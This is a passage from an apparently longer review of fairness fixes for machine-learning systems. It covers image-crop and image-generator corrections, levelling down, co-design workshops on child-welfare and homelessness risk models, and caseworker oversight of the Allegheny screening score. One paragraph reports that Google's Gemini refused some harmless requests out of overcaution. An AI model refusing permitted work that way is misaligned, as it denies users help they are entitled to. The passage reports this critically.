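These are good reasons to let people choose, but weaker evidence that a corrected model would have failed, because Yee and colleagues didn't build one. They also didn't test the alternatives on users. They say someone should, though I suspect the lack of user testing matters less than it seems to.

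Twitter could stop using the model with little loss because it already had the whole photo to show instead, but a hospital with a flawed triage model has no such substitute.

Twitter followed most of the advice. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed photos of standard shapes in full on phones, and in May it released this to everyone, along with a preview of how a picture would look before posting. It concluded that cropping is "a decision best made by people". Twitter mentions positive feedback but gives no figures. Cropping can't favour anyone in a photo that appears in full, though, so no measurement is needed to show that. The main drawback is that photos take up more of the screen, which automatic cropping was meant to prevent.

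### Rewriting the request

An image generator can't leave out a firefighter's appearance the way Smart Compose can leave out a pronoun. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that adds variety to the generator's images of people, applied "at the system level" when a request describes a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't report how often the technique added variety where it didn't belong.

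Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested the next version, DALL·E 3, in March and April 2024. This version used a language model to expand each short request into a detailed description for the image model. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the description included the phrase "diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for just "rich people", the description didn't mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it.

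They also asked 20 times for "a successful person". None of the 20 expanded descriptions mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, but every picture showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, so the image model had supplied those traits. Twenty pictures from one product is a small test, but 20 out of 20 is unlikely to be luck. The result shows that when a model is corrected from outside, its biases return whenever a request doesn't trigger the correction.

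Google's Gemini app had the opposite problem in February 2024, when users found that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the app's generation of pictures of people three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that the feature failed because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was wrong, and because the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Yet Raghavan, who had earlier overseen Gmail's engineering, had previously told Reuters that being conservative was the only reliable technique Google had for Smart Compose.

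Google didn't say exactly where the tuning took place. Gemini rewrote users' requests before sending them to an image model, Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* traces the trouble to that step, but notes that Google hadn't confirmed this. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, got Gemini to reveal its rewritten requests, which explicitly added ethnicities. So at least part of the correction probably took place outside the image model.

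Gemini is a good example of a system-level change that went wrong, but debiasing wouldn't necessarily have been safer, since an image model trained to show variety in every picture would have drawn the same soldiers. Whichever method a team uses, it has to test requests where the correction should change nothing as well as those where it should help.

Filters can themselves cause unfairness. When OpenAI removed graphic and explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, the resulting models sometimes produced more men and fewer women, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Women were over-represented in the sexual images that the filter caught. OpenAI made the filter less strict for DALL·E 3, which reduced the bias, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. Filters around finished language models can also treat groups unequally, as in the uneven refusals that Vladimirova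 and colleagues describe.

### Is a blocked label a form of levelling down?

Blocking a label for everyone removes an unfair error by making the product worse. This is similar to levelling down in lending, where a bank equalises loans by cutting those it makes to the majority. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) contains the best-developed argument against levelling down.

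Their main example is a model that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the model catches 90 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Engineers could have it flag more of the Black patients it is unsure about, so that it catches 75 of them but raises more false alarms. If going further would produce too many false alarms, the engineers could close the remaining gap of 15 by having the model catch only 75 of the white patients. That would make the fairness metric perfect, but 15 more white patients would have an undetected cancer and no Black patients would benefit.

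Debiasing software tends to worsen results for the better-served group because a parity metric measures only whether two rates are equal, not how high they are. Among the models that pass, engineers usually pick the most accurate. Changing decisions on the cases a model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, so the software improves some results for the worse-served group and worsens some for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-served group's rate. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove levelling down, since some of the loss may have been necessary to help the other group. Teams often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether the loss was necessary.

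Their remedy is to require a minimum rate for every group, such as catching at least 75% of cancers, instead of equal rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality but adding the condition that no group ends up worse off than it would have been without any fairness rule. This prevents levelling down, but in the cancer example it would mean catching cancer in 90 of the Black patients, which the engineers had already found they couldn't do without too many false alarms.

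Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example from outside computing. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it was ordered to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. White residents lost their pools, while Black residents gained nothing and learned that the city would rather close its pools than integrate them.

Unlike the pool closure, Google's block isn't levelling down in the strict sense, which requires that nobody benefits. Everyone loses a minor convenience, but Black users are spared a serious insult because the app can no longer label them as gorillas, whether or not that is a good trade. Leaving pronouns out of Gmail's suggestions isn't strict levelling down either, since it also spares some people an insult. Twitter's change comes closer to levelling up, since the people its crop used to cut out now appear in the picture along with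 everyone else.

The objection does apply to a design change that withdraws something people need. If a hospital switched off its cancer model for everyone because it worked less well for Black patients, and doctors working without it caught fewer cancers in both groups, the hospital would have done what Jackson did. Design changes can be cruder than debiasing because they tend to remove a whole function, while debiasing changes the results in only some cases. They are also easier to notice, since anyone can discover that a search for gorillas finds nothing, whereas a patient can't see that engineers have moved a threshold.

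Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that equal treatment can still stigmatise people, and this argument does count against the Photos block. Alciné was dismayed to learn in 2023 that Google hadn't fully solved the problem, and said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." The block ended the insult but suggested that Google still didn't trust its software to tell Black people from apes.

### When is a fail-soft change enough?

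A fail-soft change can be a permanent solution when a better model wouldn't help. No model can infer an investor's sex from a sentence that doesn't indicate it, and a photo has no correct crop for Twitter to predict. In both cases, the user can easily supply what is missing. Showing two translations is a good permanent solution for the same reason, if the system does it reliably.

Hiding an output is a stopgap when a correct answer exists but the model fails to find it, as happened with Google Photos in 2015. Blocking the label within days was sensible because collecting better data takes much longer, but the fault in the model still needed fixing, especially if other products might share it. A team that hides an output should keep testing it and decide in advance what error rate would be low enough to restore it. Otherwise, once the complaints stop, the team has little reason to revisit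 the decision.

The acceptable error rate may be extremely low. If the app examined a billion photos of people and made this mistake once in a million, it would produce 1,000 insulting labels. Mitchell could reasonably conclude that being able to search for gorillas isn't worth that. The same reasoning wouldn't justify permanently withdrawing a tool that finds cancers, where *B* is large too.

Fail-soft changes help least when a model decides who gets something. A bank can soften a wrong refusal only by changing what happens afterward, such as by offering a quick second review.

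Teams also have to decide whose harm to count in *H*. If Ordóñez is right about why Google kept the block, the company was counting damage to its own reputation, which could keep a label hidden long after the model stopped making the mistake.

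## What do affected people and frontline workers ask for in co-design?

Product teams usually weigh the harm from a mistake without asking the people who would suffer it. In co-design research, people who will use a system or be subject to it help shape it, usually in workshops. Much of this research is about predictive risk models, which score people on the likelihood of a bad outcome, and several of the most detailed studies concern child protection in the United States.

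Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, decide which families to investigate, and can take children into foster care. An estimated 37% of American children go through an investigation by age 18, according to a talk by Chouldechova (2020), *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered predictive models for this work and 11 were using them. Workers mostly use the models' scores when deciding whether and how to investigate a report. Officials rarely observe abuse directly, so developers train the models to predict a proxy for it in the records.

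### Seven workshops on child protection

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents who had been through the system, and 20 worked for an agency or had studied child social work, with some overlap between the two groups. The others included lawyers, a teacher and two doctoral students. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, and only two knew much about the technical side of the models.

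In the first ten minutes of each workshop, facilitators used diagrams to explain how developers build a risk model and where agencies use it. Participants then spent an hour discussing three questions: what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, what the pros and cons of the models are, and how workers should act in an ideal system. Two of the questions did not mention the models, so that people could talk about the agencies themselves. Participants typed comments into a document that later groups could read and add to. In the last 20 minutes, each person wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies and presented two of them. The group then made one list, without having to agree on it.

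Participants also filled in a short survey before and after the workshop. Of the 32 who answered, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Asked whether they trusted the agencies to make unbiased decisions, 26 said no and one said yes.

It isn't clear how many people arrived with those views about the models. Stapleton and colleagues write that the workshops did not significantly change anyone's perspective, but they report in their appendix that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement on this question. If these are the same 19 who ended up opposed, nobody had disagreed beforehand and all of them changed their answer within about 90 minutes. The appendix may contain an error, since most participants also said that the workshop had barely changed their views. For now, it is safer to treat the 19 as people who opposed the models after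 hearing about and discussing them.

Their reasons were more about the agencies than about statistics. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. She expected that parents would have to fight a model as well as the agency: "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Caseworkers feared that if they overruled a score and a child later died, the score would be used against them. Stapleton and colleagues were surprised by how often parents and workers agreed, though they suspect that workers who dislike the system were more likely to sign up.

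Debiasing would address few of these complaints. A model that wrongly flags Black and white families at the same rate can still lead to an investigation of a mother who asked for help.

### What they proposed

Stapleton and colleagues list which participants raised each idea. Counting them gives a rough picture of what came up most, although these were remarks in open discussion and nobody voted on them:

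| Proposal | People cited | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Improve hiring, training, working conditions and team decisions | 14 | Costs money every year |
| Use the data to evaluate agencies, staff and services | 12 | The agencies hold the data |
| Give money directly to families or communities | 9 | Needs a much larger budget than a model does |
| Change laws and policies | 7 | Slow, and outside an agency's control |
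| Use scores to direct services and not investigations | 5, some with doubts | Contact with services can lead to a report |
| Advise reporters when not to make a report | 2 | Some children who need protection may be missed |

The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued for evaluating agencies. If a family has had six open cases, she said, the agency has failed to help it six times. A risk model uses those six cases as evidence against the parents, but the same records could show which offices, foster homes or services leave families no better off.

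US law requires teachers, doctors and some other professionals to report suspected maltreatment. An administrator and a caseworker suggested a tool to help these professionals decide whether to report a family or contact a support service first. The tool would still be a model, and its false negatives would be children in danger whom nobody reported. A team would have to check its error rates for each group as carefully as those of a model that recommends investigations.

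Using scores to direct services is fail-soft, meaning that mistakes do less harm, only if an offer of help doesn't also increase a family's chance of being investigated. A family that the model wrongly flags would get an offer of child care instead of a visit from an investigator. But the staff who provide services often have a legal duty to report, and one participant said that "people can't ask for help without a report". A caseworker added that families who have more contact with public services get reported more.

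The participants who wanted to give families money pointed to current agency spending. A caseworker said that a mother on welfare in California might get $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in the caseworker's county got at least $1,000. Stapleton and colleagues note that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, paid its model's developers over $1 million, which would give about 83 families $1,000 a month for a year. That would help those families a great deal, but cancelling a model would pay for only a small part of the change participants wanted.

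Some participants suggested ways to limit the damage if agencies kept their models. They wanted strict rules on what a score could be used for, regular evaluation, and a role for families in decisions about technology. Ten asked for models that leave out demographic information and postcodes. Leaving out this information is a weak way to remove discrimination, but one parent was making a different point. She thought it unfair to hold her neighbours' cases against her, which a model could do even if its error rates were equal.

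A few participants thought that models could help while larger reforms were under way. One, who licensed facilities for a human services department, said that systemic discrimination needed deeper changes but that these would not happen overnight. This participant thought that "in the meantime" a model with the right data might make daily decisions somewhat less subjective. An administrator, a project manager and the head of a private services agency said similar things. All four worked in or around the system, and two had also been investigated themselves.

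Their argument deserves more weight than it gets in the discussion. Caseworkers will make thousands of decisions before any legislature changes the law, and if a score improves those decisions, families and children benefit now. A child-protection trial that measured outcomes can provide better evidence than a workshop on whether a score does improve them. The opponents' best reply is that a temporary tool can become permanent once an agency has paid for it and trained its staff to use it.

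People's opinions about the models did not always follow from their opinions about the agencies. In one workshop, all four participants worked in the field and favoured abolishing the child welfare system, but two of them wanted to keep the predictive tools. One parent wanted to reform the system but abolish the models. Because affected people disagree, anyone who promises to do what they want will have to choose between their views.

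### How the question affected the answer

Three years earlier, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* with 83 people, also a mix of families, agency employees and service providers. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the researchers worked with an agency to help develop a model, and asked participants about scenarios connected to particular design choices. The research centre CSDA says in *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government* that the aim was to see whether community views could inform guidelines for the trusted use of algorithms, an aim that assumes governments will use them.

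Brown and colleagues used a method from the New Zealand design group Toi Āria, described in *The Comfort Board*. A facilitator reads out a scenario, and participants stand on a large floor mat at the point that shows how much they trust what is happening and how much benefit they see in it. Tech New Zealand explains that another project using the method left deliberate gaps in the scenarios so that people would say what made them uncomfortable. This can reveal strong objections, but a scale of comfort leads more naturally to asking what would make people more comfortable than to asking whether the thing should exist.

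Brown and colleagues concluded that distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms, and they proposed more transparency and better communication. Participants in the later workshops, who could propose anything, mostly wanted different rules, more control, more money for families, or no model. When one administrator suggested that families might mind the words "high need" less than "high risk", others replied that they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model.

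A scenario in Chouldechova's slides shows how much can depend on the question an agency asks. Participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. They felt it was a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and a bigger threat if the figure was four in five. They were wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool. An agency that asked only how to communicate better could decide to offer the visits without mentioning the score. If it had asked whether it needed the score, it might have offered visits to every young mother in the area, which would cost more but avoid a secret ranking.

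The two studies differed in more than the question they asked. Stapleton and colleagues recruited about a third of their participants through an organisation for affected parents, and their invitation said they wanted to identify people's "concerns" with the technology. Both choices probably attracted critics. The 2019 paper, on the other hand, was co-written by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who had helped to develop Allegheny County's model. Chouldechova was involved in both studies.

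Participants' complaints differed less between the two studies than the remedies they proposed. According to a summary in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020), participants in the 2019 workshops objected that algorithms judge families by their deficits, and they questioned bias in the data. Ten participants in the later study likewise wanted agencies to look at families' strengths. This suggests that the narrower question still let people say what was wrong but limited the remedies they could propose.

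### The same method of asking, applied to housing

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to ask about both a model's purpose and its details. The researchers studied a US county that uses a model to rank homeless people for housing. The model predicts three outcomes for an applicant who stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded hospital stay for mental illness, and time in jail. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores get priority.

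The researchers met 21 people one at a time: 12 who were or had been homeless, 5 from non-profit services and 4 county workers. They showed each person eight short comic strips, one for each stage of the model's development, from the choice of problem to the handling of feedback. Each strip set up a decision and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The researchers then shared a few anonymous answers from earlier participants before revealing what the county had done. Because the meetings were individual, nobody had to criticise the county in front of a caseworker.

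People without any training in AI immediately questioned the choice of label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. A formerly homeless participant said that the county seemed to prioritize people who cause problems for others over those who suffer inwardly. A service provider noticed that hospital stays and similar events cost public institutions money, and thought the model might be measuring that cost more than harm to the person. A sick man who sleeps outdoors, avoids hospitals and never gets arrested could receive a low score.

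Reweighting the data wouldn't help him. The model could predict jail and hospital visits accurately, with equal error rates for every group, and still miss him because those visits are the wrong thing to predict. The county would have to change what the label measures. One provider suggested judging the whole programme by whether the people it served ended up better off.

Some participants rejected ranking people for housing. One asked what more the county needed to hear before it thought them "important enough to live somewhere". The question is reasonable, but the county had vacancies for fewer than half of the people who needed a home, so until it has more housing, someone has to decide who gets housed first.

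The county's previous method also shows that doing without a model has drawbacks. Staff used a long questionnaire that asked, for example, whether applicants had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that such questions forced people to relive bad experiences and produced unreliable answers. But service providers had been able to discuss the questionnaire and suggest changes at least once a year. For the model, they remembered a few information sessions before launch and no follow-up. County workers told the researchers that many colleagues doubted outsiders could say anything useful about something so technical, but the comic strips are good evidence that outsiders can.

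### Do the alternatives work?

The two sets of child-protection workshops and the housing study did not test any of the proposals. The best-known evidence on changing a service instead of predicting who will fail to use it comes from the courts. Selbst and colleagues had suggested that a county worried about missed hearings might do better to ask why people miss them. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested two simple ways to reduce missed hearings among people summoned for low-level offences in New York City.

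Researchers studied two ways to reduce missed court appearances. The first was a new summons form that displayed the date and place of the hearing prominently and stated clearly that missing it would lead to an arrest warrant. They compared people who received a summons around the time officers switched forms, and found that the new form reduced missed appearances by 13%. The second was a set of text reminders, which they tested in a randomised experiment with people who had given a phone number. The reminders reduced missed appearances by 21% on average. They estimated that together the two changes led to about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

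These are relative reductions. If 40 in every 100 people would have missed court, the reminders would bring that down to about 32. The courts achieved these reductions without scoring anyone. Everyone can get the clearer form, and a reminder does no harm to someone who would have come anyway, so false positives are not a concern.

The reminder results are weaker evidence about fairness between groups. If 40% of one group and 20% of another missed their hearings, and reminders cut both rates by a fifth, to 32% and 16%, fewer people from both groups would face arrest. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 16, but people in the first group would still be twice as likely to miss court. Reminders also don't help someone who remembers the date but can't get time off work. A court could use a risk model alongside reminders, so their success doesn't prove that the model is useless.

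The approach works best when an agency can offer everyone a cheap remedy, as it can for forgotten court dates but not for homelessness or child neglect. Stapleton and colleagues cite research that links poverty to neglect, which makes cash for families a plausible idea, but a trial would have to measure how much neglect a given payment prevents. Their participants disagreed even about the cheaper options. Several suggested returning to the paper checklists agencies used before the models, while a caseworker admitted to routinely overriding the checklist to get the desired result.

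Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to feed information to several algorithms and then do extra work to repair the disruption the algorithms caused. One simple tool, something between a predictive model and no model, led to better outcomes. Its design supported caseworkers' own decisions and accounted for how trauma affects children. But the agency had to invest heavily in what was needed to use it properly, so other agencies that only copied the tool might not get the same result.

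### The case against participation

Critics, including some who support co-design, have several objections to it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation gains legitimacy by involving people without giving them any real say. It compares this to foreign aid and city planning, where officials have long held public consultations and then ignored the results. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes an earlier example in computing, when large US companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve their office products. Customers got better products, but the people who took part didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

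Sloane and colleagues also object to unpaid labour. People who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human, or whose phones supply traffic data to Google Maps, improve machine learning products, often without knowing it. That complaint applies less to the workshops discussed here, which paid participants. Kuo and colleagues paid $60 for a session that lasted 108 minutes on average, or about $33 an hour, and Stapleton and colleagues paid $50 for a workshop and two surveys, or a little under $30 an hour. They acknowledge, though, that researchers get academic credit for ideas from anonymous participants.

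The participants had noticed this too. One parent asked the lead researcher whether he was doing the study to help families or to further his career. A participant with training in psychology and law suspected that the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to learn the objections in advance so they could overcome them. Stapleton and colleagues, who had no link to any agency, thought the way most earlier research had been done justified the suspicion.

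The most systematic evidence is from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, who examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved:

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
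| Have a say in the model's type, features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample. They included only papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants persuaded everyone to drop the idea. The other numbers don't have this problem. They show that researchers usually consult people once, and mostly about the part of a system that affects its decisions least.

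In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leaders chose who took part. Some didn't involve the affected people at all. One team designing a health counselling chatbot hired actors to play patients, and another had teachers play children. Other teams asked people to make a series of choices and trained a model to vote on their behalf. A researcher who did this found that people's priorities changed during the exercise. They first thought about their own neighbourhood but later wondered about poverty elsewhere, so a model trained on their early answers would have voted according to views they no longer held.

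Small groups can also leave out the people with the most at stake. The 35 participants in the child-protection workshops included one former foster child and one adoptee, and the researchers excluded anyone under 18. Parents know what an unjustified investigation does to a family, but a child whom the agency failed to protect has experienced the opposite mistake and might want a model that flags more families. Stapleton and colleagues list this gap among their limitations, but it weakens their conclusion that agencies should not use the models at all, because people harmed by false negatives had almost no say in it.

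### What the defenders say

The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed knew their methods fell short. One said "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Participants have their own lives and can't come to the office to make every decision. In public agencies, the law may determine who has a say, and in companies, managers set targets that leave little time to build long relationships with a community. If participants point out in those two hours that a label measures the wrong thing, the product may improve even though they have gained no power.

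Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation can be worse than none, when it exploits people, strengthens those who already dominate a group, or replaces a more serious process. This seems right when, for example, an agency later cites a public consultation as consent. The objection is less convincing against two hours of paid interviews that nobody presents as anything more, because what an organisation says about the exercise afterward matters as much as how long it lasted.

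The groups don't need to be representative to find faults in the model. Kuo and colleagues were looking for faults, not estimating what share of homeless people dislike it. One provider who spots that the model favours costly patients has found a fault, whatever the other 20 participants think. But claims about what "the community" wants would need a larger and more carefully chosen sample.

Finally, an agency is more likely to act on research that it took part in. Stapleton and colleagues concede that Brown and colleagues' project has this advantage over theirs, which agencies have no reason to listen to. Because they had no agency as a partner, they could ask whether the models should exist, but nobody had to act on the answer.

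### What would count as real influence?

Delgado and colleagues describe a scale of participation. At the bottom, an organisation consults people about their preferences. At the next level, it includes them in discussions of the options, and above that it collaborates with them on designing new ones. At the top, participants own the process and decide both how it works and what comes out of it. Delgado and colleagues want organisations to state in advance how much authority participants will have, but they don't think every project has to reach the top.

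A simpler test is whether participants could get an outcome that the organisation didn't want. Amsterdam's Participation Council fails this test on the main question, because the city took its advice on variables but overruled its advice to stop. The clearest success that Stapleton and colleagues mention happened outside any design workshop, when parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

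People shouldn't have to run a campaign to be heard, though. Stapleton and colleagues point to proposed local laws that would require elected representatives to approve government surveillance technology, including risk models. The vote would have to come before the agency signs a contract, when refusing is still easy. Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that the most affected people should come first, because changes brought by AI are almost always imposed from above. In child protection, those people would have to include adults who grew up in foster care as well as parents, since a veto held only by parents would leave out the people the system is supposed to protect.

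Affected people and frontline workers also need to keep their influence after a system launches. The county that ranks applicants for housing could bring back its yearly meeting, where service providers and homeless people questioned how the ranking works. To show that the meeting mattered, the county would need to publish each suggestion, what it did in response, and its reasons when it refused.

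## Does leaving the last decision to a person make the outcome fairer?

Few organisations give affected people a regular say in how a model works. Far more have a member of staff make the final decision, as some laws require, in the hope that this person will catch the model's mistakes. But people may follow a computer despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or disregard it after seeing it make errors (algorithm aversion). They may also overrule it more readily for one group than for another.

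To learn whether the person helps, researchers would have to compare people using a model with the model alone. Most studies instead compare people who have a model with people who don't, which shows whether the model helps. The best evidence comes from such studies, so it supports human oversight less directly than it may seem to.

### Allegheny County's workers and their risk score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse, but staff can choose which reports of neglect to follow up. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help with that choice. Its first version predicted whether, within two years, someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care if it did. Staff saw the higher of the two scores for the highest-scoring child in the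 family. When the foster-care score reached 18, the default was to investigate, and only a supervisor could decide otherwise. Supervisors did so for 21% of these children.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report that scores 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with better data that the county later sent the team.

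| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, first analysis | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the algorithm, first analysis | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Workers before the algorithm, first analysis | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Algorithm alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the algorithm, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
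| Workers before the algorithm, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

In both analyses, the gap when workers made the decision was less than half what it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the widest gaps of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but the algorithm alone did worse than the workers at every cut-off in that range.

The gap between Black and white children in the workers' decisions was almost the same before and after the county had an algorithm, at least in the new data. Staff prevented the score from making the disparity much worse, but the county would have had nearly the same disparity without the score. The comparison also uses an uncorrected score. An engineer could have set separate cut-offs for Black and white children and reached a gap of 7 points, or zero, without involving staff in the decisions, though this might not be fair or even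 lawful.

Workers overruled the score in both directions. They declined to investigate 22.3% of all the Black children and 17.6% of all the white children when the algorithm would have investigated. They did investigate 13.1% of the Black children and 19.5% of the white children when it would not have. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for that last figure, which appears to be the share of white children whom neither would have investigated.)

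To find out why, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Workers complained that the score didn't properly account for what the caller had just alleged. They also thought it was too high for families who used public services, because these families leave more records in county databases than families with private insurance. One caseworker wanted to close a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Five caseworkers said they took into account that people report Black families more readily.

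These explanations for the smaller gap are believable, because Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average. But the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, and the researchers showed the workers statistics about the gap before asking about it, so some of the explanations may be hindsight.

### Why the accuracy result flipped

Cheng and colleagues first found that the algorithm alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the workers. With the new data, the workers were correct for 50.4% and the algorithm for 48.4%.

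They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate was right if neither happened. They kept this definition in the new analysis but changed which records they included. County staff had told them that the identity numbers in the old files did not always distinguish one child from another, and had supplied a more reliable marker for families who already had an open case. The new analysis also left out reports from truancy courts. The number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

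If the new records are mostly a subset of the old ones, the published counts imply that the county had investigated about four-fifths of the records that were dropped. Staff probably had no choice about investigating many of these, because the family's case was already open. The first analysis would then have faulted workers for decisions they never made.

Stapleton and colleagues now say that nobody can tell from these data whether the algorithm alone or the workers were more accurate, and that seems right. The decision itself affects the outcome they measured. When workers chose not to investigate a family that the algorithm would have flagged, no investigator visited to find grounds for removing the child, so the algorithm may look wrong even when it was right. Workers were also trying to judge whether a child was safe now, not whether the child would be in foster care two years later.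 The racial gap in accuracy was more stable across the two analyses, at 13 to 14 points for the algorithm alone and 5 to 6 for the workers.

### Did workers notice when the score was wrong?

A software fault gave researchers a natural test of human oversight. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a family's score reached the level at which investigation was the default.

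De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly showed investigation as the default, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that default.

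The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. The fault affected the records as they entered the model, but staff could still open the correct ones, which they had used to make decisions for years. A worker who read the file carefully and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern of decisions. But the workers didn't ignore the score entirely. Among families whose correct score called for investigation by default, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

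De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect the workers' earlier experience mattered, and ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A county that relies on staff to catch errors may need to keep training them to decide without a score.

### Some of the improvement came from limiting discretion

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied how the tool affected workers' decisions over a longer period, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. It shrank most among the reports with the highest scores, by 6 points, or about two-thirds of the earlier gap for those reports.

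Those are mostly reports that are investigated by default. The tool seems to have reduced the disparity most where it left workers the least freedom, which makes it harder to credit human judgment for the reduction. Investigation rates rose at the top of the scale, so part of the narrower gap there probably came from investigating more white families rather than fewer Black families.

That isn't necessarily levelling down. The share of reports that staff closed but that still ended with a child in foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. Unnecessary investigations, by the study's measures, also fell for both groups. However, all these measures depend on later decisions by the same child protection system. The overall racial gap also widened again in later years, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

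Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in 2016 could have contributed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead the research programme behind the tool. Still, their results fit with those of Cheng and colleagues. An uncorrected algorithm deciding alone would have had the widest gap, and workers and the algorithm each seem to have offset some of the other's errors.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

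Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran the most informative test so far in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group.

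Workers could choose whether to look up the score and were free to disagree with it. Their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. The model used the family's past records but not the new allegation, which a team member had read aloud before anyone looked up the score.

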